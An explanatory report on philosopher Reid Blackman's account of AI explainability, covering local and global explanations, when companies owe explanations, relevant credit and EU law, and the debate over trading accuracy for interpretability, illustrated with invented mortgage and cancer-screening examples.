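# Reid Blackman on when companies owe an explanation of their AI

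## What does Blackman mean by explainability?

Reid Blackman is a philosopher who advises companies on the ethical risks of artificial intelligence (AI). One of his main subjects is explainability, which is how well people can explain how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Banks, employers and hospitals use AI to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and how to treat a patient, and often nobody there can say how the software reached a given result. Blackman asks which decisions a company has to be able to explain, to whom, and what a proper explanation would contain.

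Blackman taught philosophy for ten years, at Colgate University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, then founded Virtue, a consultancy that helps companies find and reduce the ethical risks of digital technology. His book *Ethical Machines* came out in July 2022, and several of his interviews about it have the same title. In one of them, The Responsible Business Podcast's *Ethical Machines*, he recalls that he had the idea for an ethics consultancy while still a professor but saw no market for it until about the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. He has also advised the Canadian government on AI regulation, according to New Books Network's *Ethical Machines*. He published a second book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, in April 2026, and was still releasing episodes of his own podcast,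 also called *Ethical Machines*, that June.

In August 2022 Blackman and Beena Ammanath of the Deloitte AI Institute published "When — and Why — You Should Explain How Your AI Works" in *Harvard Business Review*. The profile of Blackman by Thinkers50, an organization that ranks management thinkers, lists the article among his main writings. This account relies mostly on interviews in which Blackman explained his view at some length around the time of the book. It does not draw on the article's text.

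Blackman treats the subject as a matter of avoiding wrongs. On The Responsible Business Podcast he distinguishes "AI for good", using the technology to improve the world, from "AI for not bad", pursuing ordinary business goals without wronging anyone. He thinks most companies should concentrate on the second. He also thinks they can do so without choosing between Kant and the utilitarians, since people who disagree about why discrimination is wrong can still agree that it is wrong.

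### The refused mortgage

The book's third chapter, which readers can sample online as O'Reilly's *Explainability*, opens with a bank customer applying for a mortgage on the perfect house. The customer provides a name, date of birth and employment history, along with credit card statements, pay stubs and details of investments. The loan officer feeds it all into something like a photocopier, which prints a page with only the word "Nope." When the officer passes on the bad news, the customer asks why.

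The papers are the inputs and the printed word is the output. The chapter's subtitle, "The Space between the Inputs and the Outputs", names what the customer is asking about.

That space can be hard to describe because of how such a machine gets its rules. Most current AI relies on machine learning, which Blackman describes as software that learns by example. In *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy*, a 2022 MOSTLY AI podcast interview, he gives the example of a program that recognizes a dog named Pepe. The owner supplies many photographs labeled "Pepe", and the software finds a pattern that they share. A person would look at the dog's ears, nose and coloring, whereas the software analyzes thousands of pixels and the mathematical relations among them. The pattern it finds is too complicated for anyone to hold in mind.

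A mortgage model learns in much the same way. The bank supplies records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The software starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers, uses it to predict what each borrower did, compares the predictions with the facts, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this a great many times. Nobody writes down a rule about income or debt. The rule the model ends up following consists of the final values of all those numbers, and a large model has a great many of them. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt describes models with millions of features in a web of dependent behaviors.

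The result is a black box, which is a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose intermediate steps they do not understand. Dave Gilson, writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, gives nearly the same definition and also uses lending as an example. An engineer at the bank could print out every number in the model and still not understand why this customer's application failed. Blackman attributes this to the limits of the human intellect. A bank might also leave its customers uninformed by keeping a simple formula secret, but it could fix that by disclosing the formula, whereas a bank using a black box in Blackman's sense has nothing intelligible to disclose.

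### The applicant at 45%

People who ask "Why?" may want any of several different things, as a simple example invented for this report shows. Suppose a bank refuses any mortgage whose repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month asks for a loan that would cost $2,250 a month, or 45% of her income, so the bank turns her down.

A bank that refuses a woman a loan could tell her that her repayments would come to 45% of her income and that this is too much. That is a local explanation, an account of why a system gave one particular output. The bank could also tell her that it refuses everyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. That is a global explanation, an account of the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Suppose she replies that 40% seems a low limit, and that she has paid more than that in rent for years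 without missing a month. Repeating the policy will not answer her, because she is asking for a justification, a reason to think the rules are good or fair. The bank might show her that borrowers above 40% have fallen behind much more often than borrowers below it. It might also have to admit that somebody picked the figure long ago and nobody has reviewed it since.

Blackman separates all three. In the MOSTLY AI interview, the local question is why Reid was denied a mortgage, and the global question is what rules decide who gets one. He calls these "the rules of the game" and spends more time on them than on the individual case, because if they are opaque, he says, nobody can begin to assess them for "justifiability, which is what we really care about". So on his account, people often want to know the rules largely in order to judge them.

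A local explanation can be true and still leave out what matters. The invented bank might instead apply the 40% limit to most people but allow 50% to customers who hold investments with it. It would correctly tell the applicant at 45%, who has no investments, that her repayments were too high for her income. She could check the arithmetic and be satisfied, without learning that the bank lent to someone else with the same income and repayments. Only the global explanation would reveal the double standard, and people would still have to argue about whether the bank is entitled to it.

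According to getAbstract, a service that summarizes business books, Blackman wants the "machine explanations" in his book to be true, easy to use and intelligible, and to let the person affected see whether the decision was sensible and fair. That last demand is harder to meet than it looks, because the person affected, the decision subject, cannot see this from a local explanation alone. She needs the rule and some grounds for evaluating it.

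Even knowing the rule may not be enough to judge whether it is fair. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out that techniques for explaining a model may satisfy existing law without helping anyone assess whether the basis for its decisions is defensible. Once a rule is described to them, people usually judge it by intuition, often without noticing. This is easy with the 40% rule, since anyone can see why a lender would worry about large repayments. But machine learning is appealing partly because it finds statistical relationships nobody would have guessed. A bank might discover that its model marks people down for applying late at night and still have no idea whether that rule is fair. Blackman's distinction between explaining and justifying allows for this case, but in his usual examples the problem is that nobody knows the rules.

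Other writers define explainability differently. Tim Miller, who notes that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have no agreed definition, counts a decision as explainable if someone can understand why it was made and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. For the applicant at 45%, the second part would mean learning that she would get the loan if she cut her repayments to $2,000 a month or if her income rose to $5,625. Blackman's definition, on The Responsible Business Podcast, mentions only the ability to explain what happens between the inputs and the outputs. An explanation can therefore meet Blackman's definition without meeting Miller's. Telling the applicant only that 45% was too much is a local explanation, but it gives her no target.

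### Simple models and second methods

A company that wants explanations has two broad ways of getting them. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its working directly. The 40% rule is an extreme example. A more realistic one comes from Blackman's conversation with Leavy (2022), in *Can Machines Be Ethical?*, where he says that getting rid of a black box might mean giving up deep learning, the many-layered kind of machine learning, for something like linear regression. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A lender's version might look like this:

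score = (a × income) − (b × monthly repayments) + (c × years in current job)

The software still learns the weights a, b and c from past borrowers, but a loan officer can then see how much each factor counts and redo the sum by hand for any applicant. The formula is the global explanation, and one applicant's sum is the local one.

The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards. Blackman mentions two such methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME takes one application, makes many slightly altered copies, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the gap between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, so that a large share might go to repayments and a small one to employment history. Neither method makes the model simpler, and the explanation may be inaccurate.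 If the model relies on postcodes, and people in some postcodes tend to have lower incomes, the method may attribute the postcode's effect to income. The applicant would then get a plausible reason that had little to do with her refusal.

With an interpretable model, one formula provides both the local and the global explanations that Blackman distinguishes. With a black box, a company may be able to get a rough local explanation for each applicant but still be unable to state the global rules of the game, which Blackman most wants it to examine.

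### Explaining the machine and explaining the people who built it

Somebody at the bank also chose what the model should predict, which records it should learn from and how high a score an applicant would need. An applicant might reasonably ask about those choices too. Blackman says on The Responsible Business Podcast that a company sometimes needs explainable outputs and sometimes needs to be transparent about the decisions it made in designing the system. A bank could do either without the other. It could publish a full record of its design meetings while the finished model remained a black box, or state the 40% rule without saying who chose the figure.

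Blackman does not always distinguish explainability from transparency. The book's subtitle includes the phrase "Totally Unbiased, Transparent, and Respectful AI", where "transparent" corresponds to the chapter on explainability. In getAbstract's summary of the material on privacy, the same word refers to telling consumers that a company is collecting their data. In the opening of the book's conclusion, O'Reilly's *Two Surprises*, Blackman teases the AI ethics crowd for its buzzwords and lists transparency and explainability as two of them. It is simplest to use "explainability" only for how a system gets from inputs to outputs, which is how Blackman defines it when asked directly.

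### Should explainability be its own category of risk?

Blackman pays a lot of attention to explainability, but in a 2023 interview, Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, he recommends that companies not make it a separate category in their ethical risk programs, although many do. His reason is that AI is only one of the technologies a company will have to deal with. Explainability, he says, "has nothing to do with blockchain", the technology for keeping a shared record of transactions across many computers, so reviewers of a blockchain project would have to fill in a heading that didn't apply. He warns companies not to "overfit" their ethics programs to AI, playing on the term for a machine-learning model that matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

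*Ethical Machines* has a separate chapter on explainability, and Thinkers50 describes bias, explainability and privacy as the book's "big three" ethical risks of AI. This is easy to reconcile with the advice, because the book is about AI, and Blackman grants in the Pondering AI interview that an explainability category is fine for a company that deals only with AI. He says on The Responsible Business Podcast that he chose those three risks because they follow from how machine learning works: it finds patterns that may be too complex to understand, some of the patterns are discriminatory, and finding them takes a lot of data about people.

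The blockchain argument itself is weaker. In the same interview, Blackman says that blockchain is also unlikely to cause discrimination, because it does not recognize patterns. If companies should drop a category because it does not apply to blockchain, they should drop bias too, and he does not suggest that. He also says, a few minutes before giving the advice, that black boxes will turn up in quantum computing as well as in AI. So the category would apply to at least two of the technologies he expects companies to adopt. For the others, a reviewer could write "not applicable".

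His earlier remarks contain a better argument for the same advice. Discrimination wrongs people whatever technology a company uses, but a black box that sorts photographs of Pepe wrongs nobody. Explainability is a property of a system, and its absence matters when it causes or hides a wrong, as when a bank cannot tell whether it is refusing people unfairly. In *Book Report*, the reviewer Emily Gorcenski (2023) compares the book's three headings with the principles of medical research ethics: beneficence, justice and respect for persons. Explainability, the middle heading, is odd by comparison, since justice is worth pursuing for its own sake and explainability mostly is not. A company could reasonably list the wrongs it wants to avoid and then ask, for each new technology, whether a black box would make any of them more likely.

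In the MOSTLY AI interview, Blackman complains about broad "responsible AI" programs that put ethics, cybersecurity and model reliability under one label. He says companies then give themselves good marks for the parts they already understand, and no one person owns the whole. Explainability could be overlooked in the same way if a company takes his advice to drop it as a category and puts it under a general heading such as fairness. This is a particular risk if the company's reviewers know discrimination law but have never asked an engineer how a model works. The company would still need to make it somebody's job to ask how the model works before it goes into use.

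## When is an explanation owed, and to whom?

Finding out how a model works takes time and money, so a company needs to know when it owes an explanation. Blackman answers this most fully in the MOSTLY AI interview, where he gives two ethical reasons for explaining a decision: respect for the person it affects, and the need to check that the rules are fair. He also mentions practical reasons, such as finding faults in the software and satisfying regulators.

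### What respect requires

Blackman imagines walking up to someone, pushing them and refusing to say why. The refusal would be a further insult. He thinks much the same of an organization that turns someone down for a mortgage, a job interview or a university place, or quotes them an insurance premium they can't afford. He says that, "all else equal", the organization owes them an explanation. They want to know why this happened to them, so they need a local explanation.

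The comparison with a shove is inexact, because pushing a stranger is wrong without an unusual excuse, whereas a bank that refuses a loan the applicant could never repay has probably done nothing wrong. Blackman separates harming people from wronging them. On The Responsible Business Podcast, he points out that people who act in self-defense harm their attackers without wronging them, and that an undetected betrayal wrongs someone even though it does no harm. He wants companies to focus on wrongs, yet in the MOSTLY AI interview he says that respect can require an explanation when you "harm" someone.

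The duty makes more sense if harm triggers it. If companies owed explanations only to people they had wronged, the bank would have to conclude that it had wronged the applicant before explaining anything to her, and the explanation is usually how she would find out whether she had been wronged.

"All else equal" leaves room for exceptions, but Blackman does not list them. A bank that suspects fraud, for example, might have good reason not to tell the applicant what raised its suspicion. He also doesn't discuss people who get what they asked for. Someone whose bank approves a loan she can't afford may end up worse off than someone it refuses, and she is much less likely to ask why.

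### Who has to know the rules?

Blackman's other ethical reason calls for a global explanation. Besides mortgages, he gives the example of a criminal defendant who receives a high risk rating, and asks whether the rules behind such a rating are just. He would rather put that question to a lawyer, an ethicist or a civil rights activist than to data scientists, because data scientists are not trained to answer it.

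So somebody competent has to know the rules, but that person need not be the applicant. A bank could show them to an internal ethics committee, which Blackman recommends setting up for hard cases. He does not say whether the bank must also show them to the people it turns down. If the bank doesn't, those applicants have to trust the committee. His interviewer, Alexandra Ebert, describes a similar gap in European data protection law, where people can ask about the decision in their own case but not about decisions on other people like them, so they cannot spot a pattern of discrimination.

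Blackman also gives safety as a reason, though only briefly. He tells Leavy that when systems diagnose patients and recommend treatment, "clearly we need to understand how they work", because lives depend on it. The purpose here is to prevent harm more than to answer a complaint, since a doctor who can see what a diagnosis is based on may catch a mistake before it hurts anyone.

Other benefits go mainly to the company. Blackman says he might want explainability to debug software that tags photographs of his dog, though it wouldn't matter ethically. A company can skip such debugging if it isn't worth the money, but it can't decide for the applicant that she doesn't need an answer. The two kinds of benefit overlap when a software fault hurts people, since debugging a mortgage model may spare good applicants a refusal.

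Blackman also thinks people need a way to report a bad decision to someone who can deal with it. He says he has yet to see an organization that does this well. An applicant who learns that the bank misread her income can do little with that information if she has no way to report the error.

### When a company need not explain

Blackman's main test is how much is at stake. Nobody needs to know how software recognizes a dog as long as it does so correctly. An explanation matters more when software predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes or whether a candidate will be good at a job.

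His dog example is also easy because the owner can look at the photograph and see whether the software is right. Xu (2021), in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*, reports a similar point from Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He says people need an explanation more for a prediction that someone will be unemployed for years, which they can't check, than for an image label, which they can check at a glance. Ghani also says that some uses, such as choosing which advertisement to show, matter too little to need one. A company could reasonably ask both how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone would notice it.

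Blackman accepts that a black box can be acceptable even when the stakes are high. He describes an investment firm whose AI performs 50% better than the best human on historical data. The firm tells its clients that the system works but that nobody really understands why. If they invest anyway, he thinks, they have given informed consent and the firm has acted reasonably. For that consent to be valid, the clients would also need to know that past results may not continue and to have a real choice. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but a job applicant may find that every large employer uses similar software, and a defendant can't choose another court.

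In the 2023 Pondering AI interview, Blackman said that regulation should "aim at the nightmares", an idea that later gave his second book its title. He thinks government must at least protect people from being blocked or seriously hindered in getting the basic goods of life, by which he means whatever a person needs for a minimally decent life. He was talking about regulation in general and doesn't say that the same principle governs legal duties to explain. If it did, the law would presumably cover decisions about housing, work and medical care. It might not cover admission to a particular university, though he lists that among the cases where respect calls for an explanation. That would be consistent with his view that a company's ethical standards should ideally go beyond the law.

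He is less clear about who owes the explanation when a company buys its software from someone else. He warns that human resources departments often buy hiring tools without knowing to ask about explainability, and he wants companies to check such products before they buy. This suggests that the employer still owes the explanation. It should, because it turns the candidate away, but it can only pass on what the vendor can tell it.

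### What each audience can use

Blackman says that whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it. The output of LIME or SHAP may make sense to a data scientist, but when it goes to customers, regulators or the executives who have to approve the system, he says, "it's not an explanation for them at all".

The decision subject usually needs a short local explanation, preferably with something she can act on. Zachary Lipton, another Carnegie Mellon researcher whom Xu interviewed, imagines a bank telling a customer that it would have approved her with six lines of credit instead of four and no late payment for 18 months. To challenge the policy itself, she would also need to know the rules.

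An employee who uses the system needs to know when to overrule it. Ghani gives the example of a hospital model that relies heavily on the day of the week patients were admitted. A doctor who knew this would be suspicious of its predictions. Hamilton Mann, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes skin cancer software that highlights the part of an image behind its diagnosis, so that a dermatologist can compare it with her own judgment. A loan officer also has to give the customer the reasons, and can't do that with a chart that only an engineer understands.

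Developers can use more technical explanations, both local and global, but they have trouble with them too. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reviews research finding that data scientists typically run several explanation methods and have no reliable way to choose when the results conflict. They tend to prefer the result that fits their intuition, which is worrying if they ran the methods to find out where their intuition was wrong.

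An explanation of one customer's case is less useful to regulators, who need to know how the model treats people in general, how it might behave in unfamiliar conditions, and whether anyone at the company is properly in charge of it.

Two British accounts divide up the audiences in more detail. One is a post by Jung and Bracke on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They trained a model on 6 million UK mortgages to predict which borrowers would default, and they distinguish five kinds of explanation.

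| Question | Example from the mortgage model |
|---|---|
| What caused this result? | The high price of one borrower's house |
| What drives results in general? | The age of the mortgage matters most |
| How does the model differ from a simpler one? | Both rely on mostly the same factors |
| How does each factor work inside the model? | How predicted risk changes with the interest rate |
| What will it do in new conditions? | What it would predict for interest rates outside its data |

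A customer will mostly ask the first question. A manager may ask about the model in general and how it compares with the old one, and either a manager or a regulator may ask about its inner mechanics. Jung and Bracke find the last question the hardest, because a complex model has no straight line that can be extended to new values, as a simple model does.

Their distinctions show that "global explanation" can mean different things. To find what generally drives results, they average thousands of local explanations. For the invented bank with a looser limit for its investors, the average would show that repayments matter a lot, but it might not reveal the double standard. So a list of important factors is not enough for Blackman, who wants the rules themselves.

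The other British account is *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), published by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, and written by staff there and at the Bank of England. Like Blackman, they think the right explanation depends on the decision and the audience. They aim for "sufficient interpretability", the point where people's demand for explanations meets what firms can supply at a reasonable cost. They expect demand to be especially high when a decision matters to someone who can influence the result, for instance by gaining a qualification.

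Blackman thinks respect can require an explanation even when the person can't act on it. If an insurer charges a man more because of his age, he can't change his age, but he may still deserve to know. People who have no idea that software rejected them won't ask for an explanation, but on Blackman's view the company may still owe them one. The FCA paper recognizes that people may want reassurance about fairness, but it disagrees with him about medicine, arguing that a critically ill patient may reasonably prefer a slightly more accurate diagnosis to one that comes with an explanation.

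### The case for a right to explanation

Blackman says that companies owe explanations but, beyond the comparison with a shove, says little about why. Philosophers have offered fuller arguments. Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge of Carnegie Mellon start from consent. Companies often justify using people's data by saying that those people agreed to it. But someone who opens a bank account can't foresee every model the bank will later train on her records, or what the bank will infer from them, so her consent isn't fully informed. It rests partly on trust that the bank will behave acceptably later, and it is incomplete unless the bank gives her some assurance of that. Part of that assurance is being ready to explain its decisions afterwards, so a company that relies on consent also takes on a duty to explain.

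As Xu reports, they think people should be able to demand an explanation of a particular decision that looks biased. They also want people to be able to learn beforehand how a company's models make decisions, so they can choose where to take their business. This information has to be fairly general, because the company hasn't made a decision about the customer yet.

For Kim and Routledge, a company needs to explain its AI because customers have agreed to let it use their data. In Blackman's investment example, consent removes the need for an explanation, since the investors have agreed to a black box. Both could be right, because the investors know what the system will do with their money, while the customers don't know what will happen to their data. The weakest step in Kim and Routledge's argument is probably the one from trust to explanation, because a company might earn trust in other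 ways, such as independent audits or prompt compensation for mistakes. The argument also does little to show that a defendant who never agreed to anything is owed an explanation.

Kate Vredenburgh, a political philosopher, makes an argument that does cover the defendant. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), banks, landlords and judges often give little or no reason for decisions they make with AI, which leaves the people affected with no basis to object. Her article "The Right to Explanation" starts from the idea that people have a right when it protects an important interest and places a tolerable burden on others. The interest is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put one's case to those in charge, plan around their rules and hold them to account. It matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't easily leave.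 People who know neither the rules nor what caused their results can't do any of this effectively, so they need explanations of both. Vredenburgh argues that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

On this argument, showing the rules to an ethics committee would not be enough, because the applicant needs them to make her own case. The argument also helps show why an explanation matters when the decision is correct. A woman who learns that the bank refused her because of her existing debts can pay them off before applying again. But the argument works only if people can use the explanations they get and someone will listen to them.

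### Would a fair decision be enough?

Perhaps people are entitled to a fair and well-grounded decision rather than an explanation, which is just one sign that they got it. Suppose one bank truthfully explains every refusal but follows a foolish rule. Another can't explain its refusals, but thorough independent tests show that its decisions are accurate and that it treats different groups equally well. Many applicants would sensibly choose the second bank.

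Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system. She recommends evaluating the outcomes instead. Lipton and Ghani lend this some support, telling Xu that explaining why a model produced one output doesn't show whether the whole model is biased. Comparing results across many people is more useful for that.

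Routledge replies that someone who was refused a loan while a similar person got one would not be satisfied to hear that the company monitors its results and makes adjustments. This reply is strongest when the mistake affects only one person. If the bank has put a stranger's debts on an applicant's file, its overall results may still look excellent, and a local explanation is the most likely way for her to discover the error. Judging by outcomes is also hard for lenders in practice, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

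But a post-hoc explanation might not help her. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that such explanations often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision, so people can't rely on them to decide what to do next or whether to blame anyone. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compares them to a court clerk's claim that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. If Blackman pushed someone and then made up a plausible reason, he would hardly have shown them respect. Post-hoc tools may not always be so unreliable. Gilson reports that two Stanford researchers tested several on credit models and were "cautiously optimistic", provided the lender picks the right one.

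Blackman's view falls on both sides of this dispute. When he asks for the rules to judge them, he values an explanation as a means to fair decisions. But he goes too far when he says nobody can even begin to assess opaque rules. Investigators can find that a model refuses one group unusually often without knowing how the model works, and in the same interview he discusses fairness metrics that companies apply to a model's outputs. He also argues from respect. If refusing to answer someone is insulting in itself, a company could make an entirely fair decision and still owe her an explanation.

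### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. As O'Shaughnessy explains, these must be the principal reasons and must accurately reflect what the lender considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The official notes allow lenders to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for the size of her repayments, where the average is 45, and 30 for time in her job, where the average is 35. The lender would name her repayments first. It would not have to tell her that its limit was 40% of income, so she is entitled to a local explanation but not to the lender's rules. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex model did not excuse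 them from giving specific reasons, and that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. The bureau's attitude has shifted with changes of administration, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from that warning.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Blackman complained in 2022 that nobody had settled what this meant. The EU's Court of Justice settled a good deal of it in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that companies must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have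 changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or data protection authority weigh the claim. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements. It puts the duty on the organization using the system, which fits Blackman's advice about bought software. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until as late as December 2027, so anyone relying on it should check which date applies.

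O'Shaughnessy concludes from five case studies that researchers' explanation techniques are often too complex, too uncertain or too limited to meet the needs of policy. The credit rules require reasons that are accurate and that an ordinary borrower can understand, and the reasons a post-hoc method produces may be neither. He thinks the techniques fit better with the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage their models, which encouraged independent staff to challenge a model with several kinds of test, none conclusive on its own. An Idaho law on software that assesses defendants before trial instead requires openness about the model and its data. That may do little for a defendant on the day of the hearing, but it lets lawyers and researchers examine the system on behalf of everyone it affects.

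## What if the more accurate system cannot be explained?

A company that owes people an explanation may find that nobody can explain its most accurate system. Blackman has no formula for this. His investment example shows that he will accept a black box for better performance if the people affected agree to it. But he also told Leavy that we clearly need to understand medical systems, because lives depend on them. Read strictly, that would rule out a black box even if it saved more lives than any system doctors could understand.

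He probably doesn't mean it so strictly. On Pondering AI, discussing an opinion piece he wrote about the messaging app Signal, he says it is a kind of fanaticism to think that one value should always trump all others. He was talking about privacy, but the objection applies equally to explainability. He doesn't treat accuracy as decisive either. In his introduction to a May 2025 episode of his own podcast, he writes that he defers to his doctor's diagnoses and asks whether people should also defer to an AI that knows more than they do. His first reaction is "hard pass!", though he concedes that the AI "does know better than us".

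Blackman is clearer about who should decide. On The Responsible Business Podcast, he says that high-risk products, such as those used in health care and lending, should go to an ethics committee whose decisions the product team must follow. He thinks it is dangerous to let a senior executive overrule the committee, because the executive's bonus may depend on the launch. The committee would still need a way to weigh an accurate black box against a less accurate model that people can understand.

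### Thirty missed patients

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is choosing between two systems for detecting a cancer. Among 1,000 patients with the cancer, the black-box system misses 50 and the interpretable one misses 80. If doctors act only on what the system reports, choosing the interpretable one leaves 30 more patients with untreated cancer.

Respect for patients can hardly justify that by itself. The 30 could object that the hospital missed their cancer so that other patients could hear how the software worked. They would get little from the explanation, because people told they are healthy rarely ask why.

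In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk.

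Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, think there may be such benefits. A doctor usually stands between the software and the patient, and doctors may make better use of a model they understand. People often reject good advice from an algorithm, especially if they find it opaque. The number of patients the hospital finally misses therefore depends on the doctors too:

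missed patients = m(1 − r) + (1,000 − m)d

Here m is the number of patients the system misses, r is the share of those patients whom doctors catch anyway, and d is the share of correct warnings that doctors dismiss. Suppose that with either system, doctors catch 10% of the patients it misses and dismiss 4% of its correct warnings. The hospital then misses 83 patients with the black box and about 109 with the interpretable model, so most of the black box's advantage remains.

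But suppose doctors can see that the interpretable model doesn't use family history, so they ask about it themselves and catch 25% of the patients the model misses. They can also see the reasons for its warnings, so they dismiss only 1% of the correct ones. The hospital would then miss about 69 patients with the interpretable model, 14 fewer than with the black box. These percentages and patient numbers are invented. To find the real percentages, the hospital would have to run a trial in which doctors used each system, and count the patients they missed.

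It would also have to count false alarms. Many such systems produce a score, and somebody chooses how high it must be to trigger a warning. Lowering that threshold might cut the interpretable model's misses from 80 to 50 but send more healthy people for biopsies. Some unnecessary biopsies are much easier to defend than 30 missed cancers. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University made a related point on Blackman's podcast. According to NYU Tandon's *Creating responsible AI in the face of our ignorance*, she said that accuracy is not "a monolithic concept" and that anyone who wants an accurate predictor has to accept some mistakes.

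### Thirty refused borrowers

Now suppose the 1,000 are people who would repay a mortgage. The black box wrongly refuses 50 of them and the interpretable model wrongly refuses 80. The extra 30 refusals do real damage, but these applicants know they were refused and can dispute it. If the bank gives them its actual reasons and listens to their objections, it might reverse half of its 80 mistakes, leaving 40. Applicants refused by the black box would have nothing specific to dispute. If only five of the 50 got their refusals overturned, 45 would remain. The patients whose cancer was missed have no such remedy, because they don't know there is a mistake to correct.

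So it is easier to justify giving up some accuracy in a loan decision than in a diagnosis. The public may agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which jurors were less likely to put explanation above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

A bank that can't explain its decisions may also struggle to answer a charge of discrimination. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes how Apple's credit card business got into trouble in 2019 after offering a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. Apple's representatives reportedly told her, "It's just the algorithm," and swore that the company wasn't discriminating.

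But simpler models can hurt borrowers too. In *Trust but Verify*, Gilson (2022) says that lenders often rely on a few dozen variables, whereas an AI model might use more than 600 and identify good borrowers whom lenders would reject using the usual score. Gilson also describes Stanford researchers who tested explanation tools. They found that the more complex credit models predicted default more accurately and, to their surprise, were also more equal across demographic groups. A bank that chose a simple model out of respect for its applicants might therefore reject more of them.

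### Does explanation have to cost accuracy?

The example assumes, as many researchers have, that the interpretable model is less accurate. In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, described an "inherent tension" between how well a system performs and how well people can explain it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this assumption in a 2019 article. The Next Web's *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (2020) sets out her argument. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or blood pressure, a simple model often does about as well as a complex one once analysts have prepared the data properly. It may even be more accurate, because analysts who can see what went wrong can fix it in the next version. A company that adds a post-hoc explanation to a black box has two systems to debug, and the explanation may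 mislead the company. In Rudin's example, the explanation method for an image classifier highlighted much the same parts of a photograph for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin also thinks the belief in a trade-off partly sustains itself. Researchers are trained in deep learning and not in interpretable methods, so few try to build an interpretable model that would prove the belief wrong. She proposed barring companies from using a black box where an interpretable model can do the same job. Her milder alternative would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

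Neither rule would force the hospital to accept 30 more missed cancers. The milder rule would require it to publish both figures. Under the stricter rule, it could still argue that a model missing 80 patients doesn't do the same job as one missing 50, but only after making a serious attempt to close the gap.

In the 2023 study that INSEAD summarizes, researchers ran a wide array of AI models on nearly 100 representative datasets and found that 70% of the time they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. A company that assumes it must choose between accuracy and explainability will therefore often be wrong. But the 70% is a share of datasets, and a hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on its own data.

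The kind of data probably matters a lot. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at INSEAD, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that early research had found little difference on simpler datasets, but that black boxes did far better on very complex, noisy ones. A mortgage application looks more like the simpler data, and a medical scan more like the complex data. Even for images, Rudin and a co-author point to studies that made recognition networks more interpretable without much loss of accuracy. The credit models that Gilson describes are an awkward case for Rudin, because lending data are mostly the sort on which she expects simple models to do well.

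Later reviews haven't settled the matter. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* reports that recent research has found the trade-off between accuracy and explainability fairly small in clinical settings or has rejected it altogether. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, reviewing several empirical studies in 2026, finds no clear tendency for accuracy to fall as explainability rises, but still considers it unclear how strict the trade-off is. To find out for its own case, a company has to build a good interpretable model and compare its accuracy with that of the system it can't explain.

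### What happens when people use the system

In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026), Buijsman's main argument is that such a comparison still leaves out too much, because a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the final decisions when people have to act on its output.

In one experiment Blackman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the verdict of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and they could change their answers. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less than the 55.5% for people who had no AI. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

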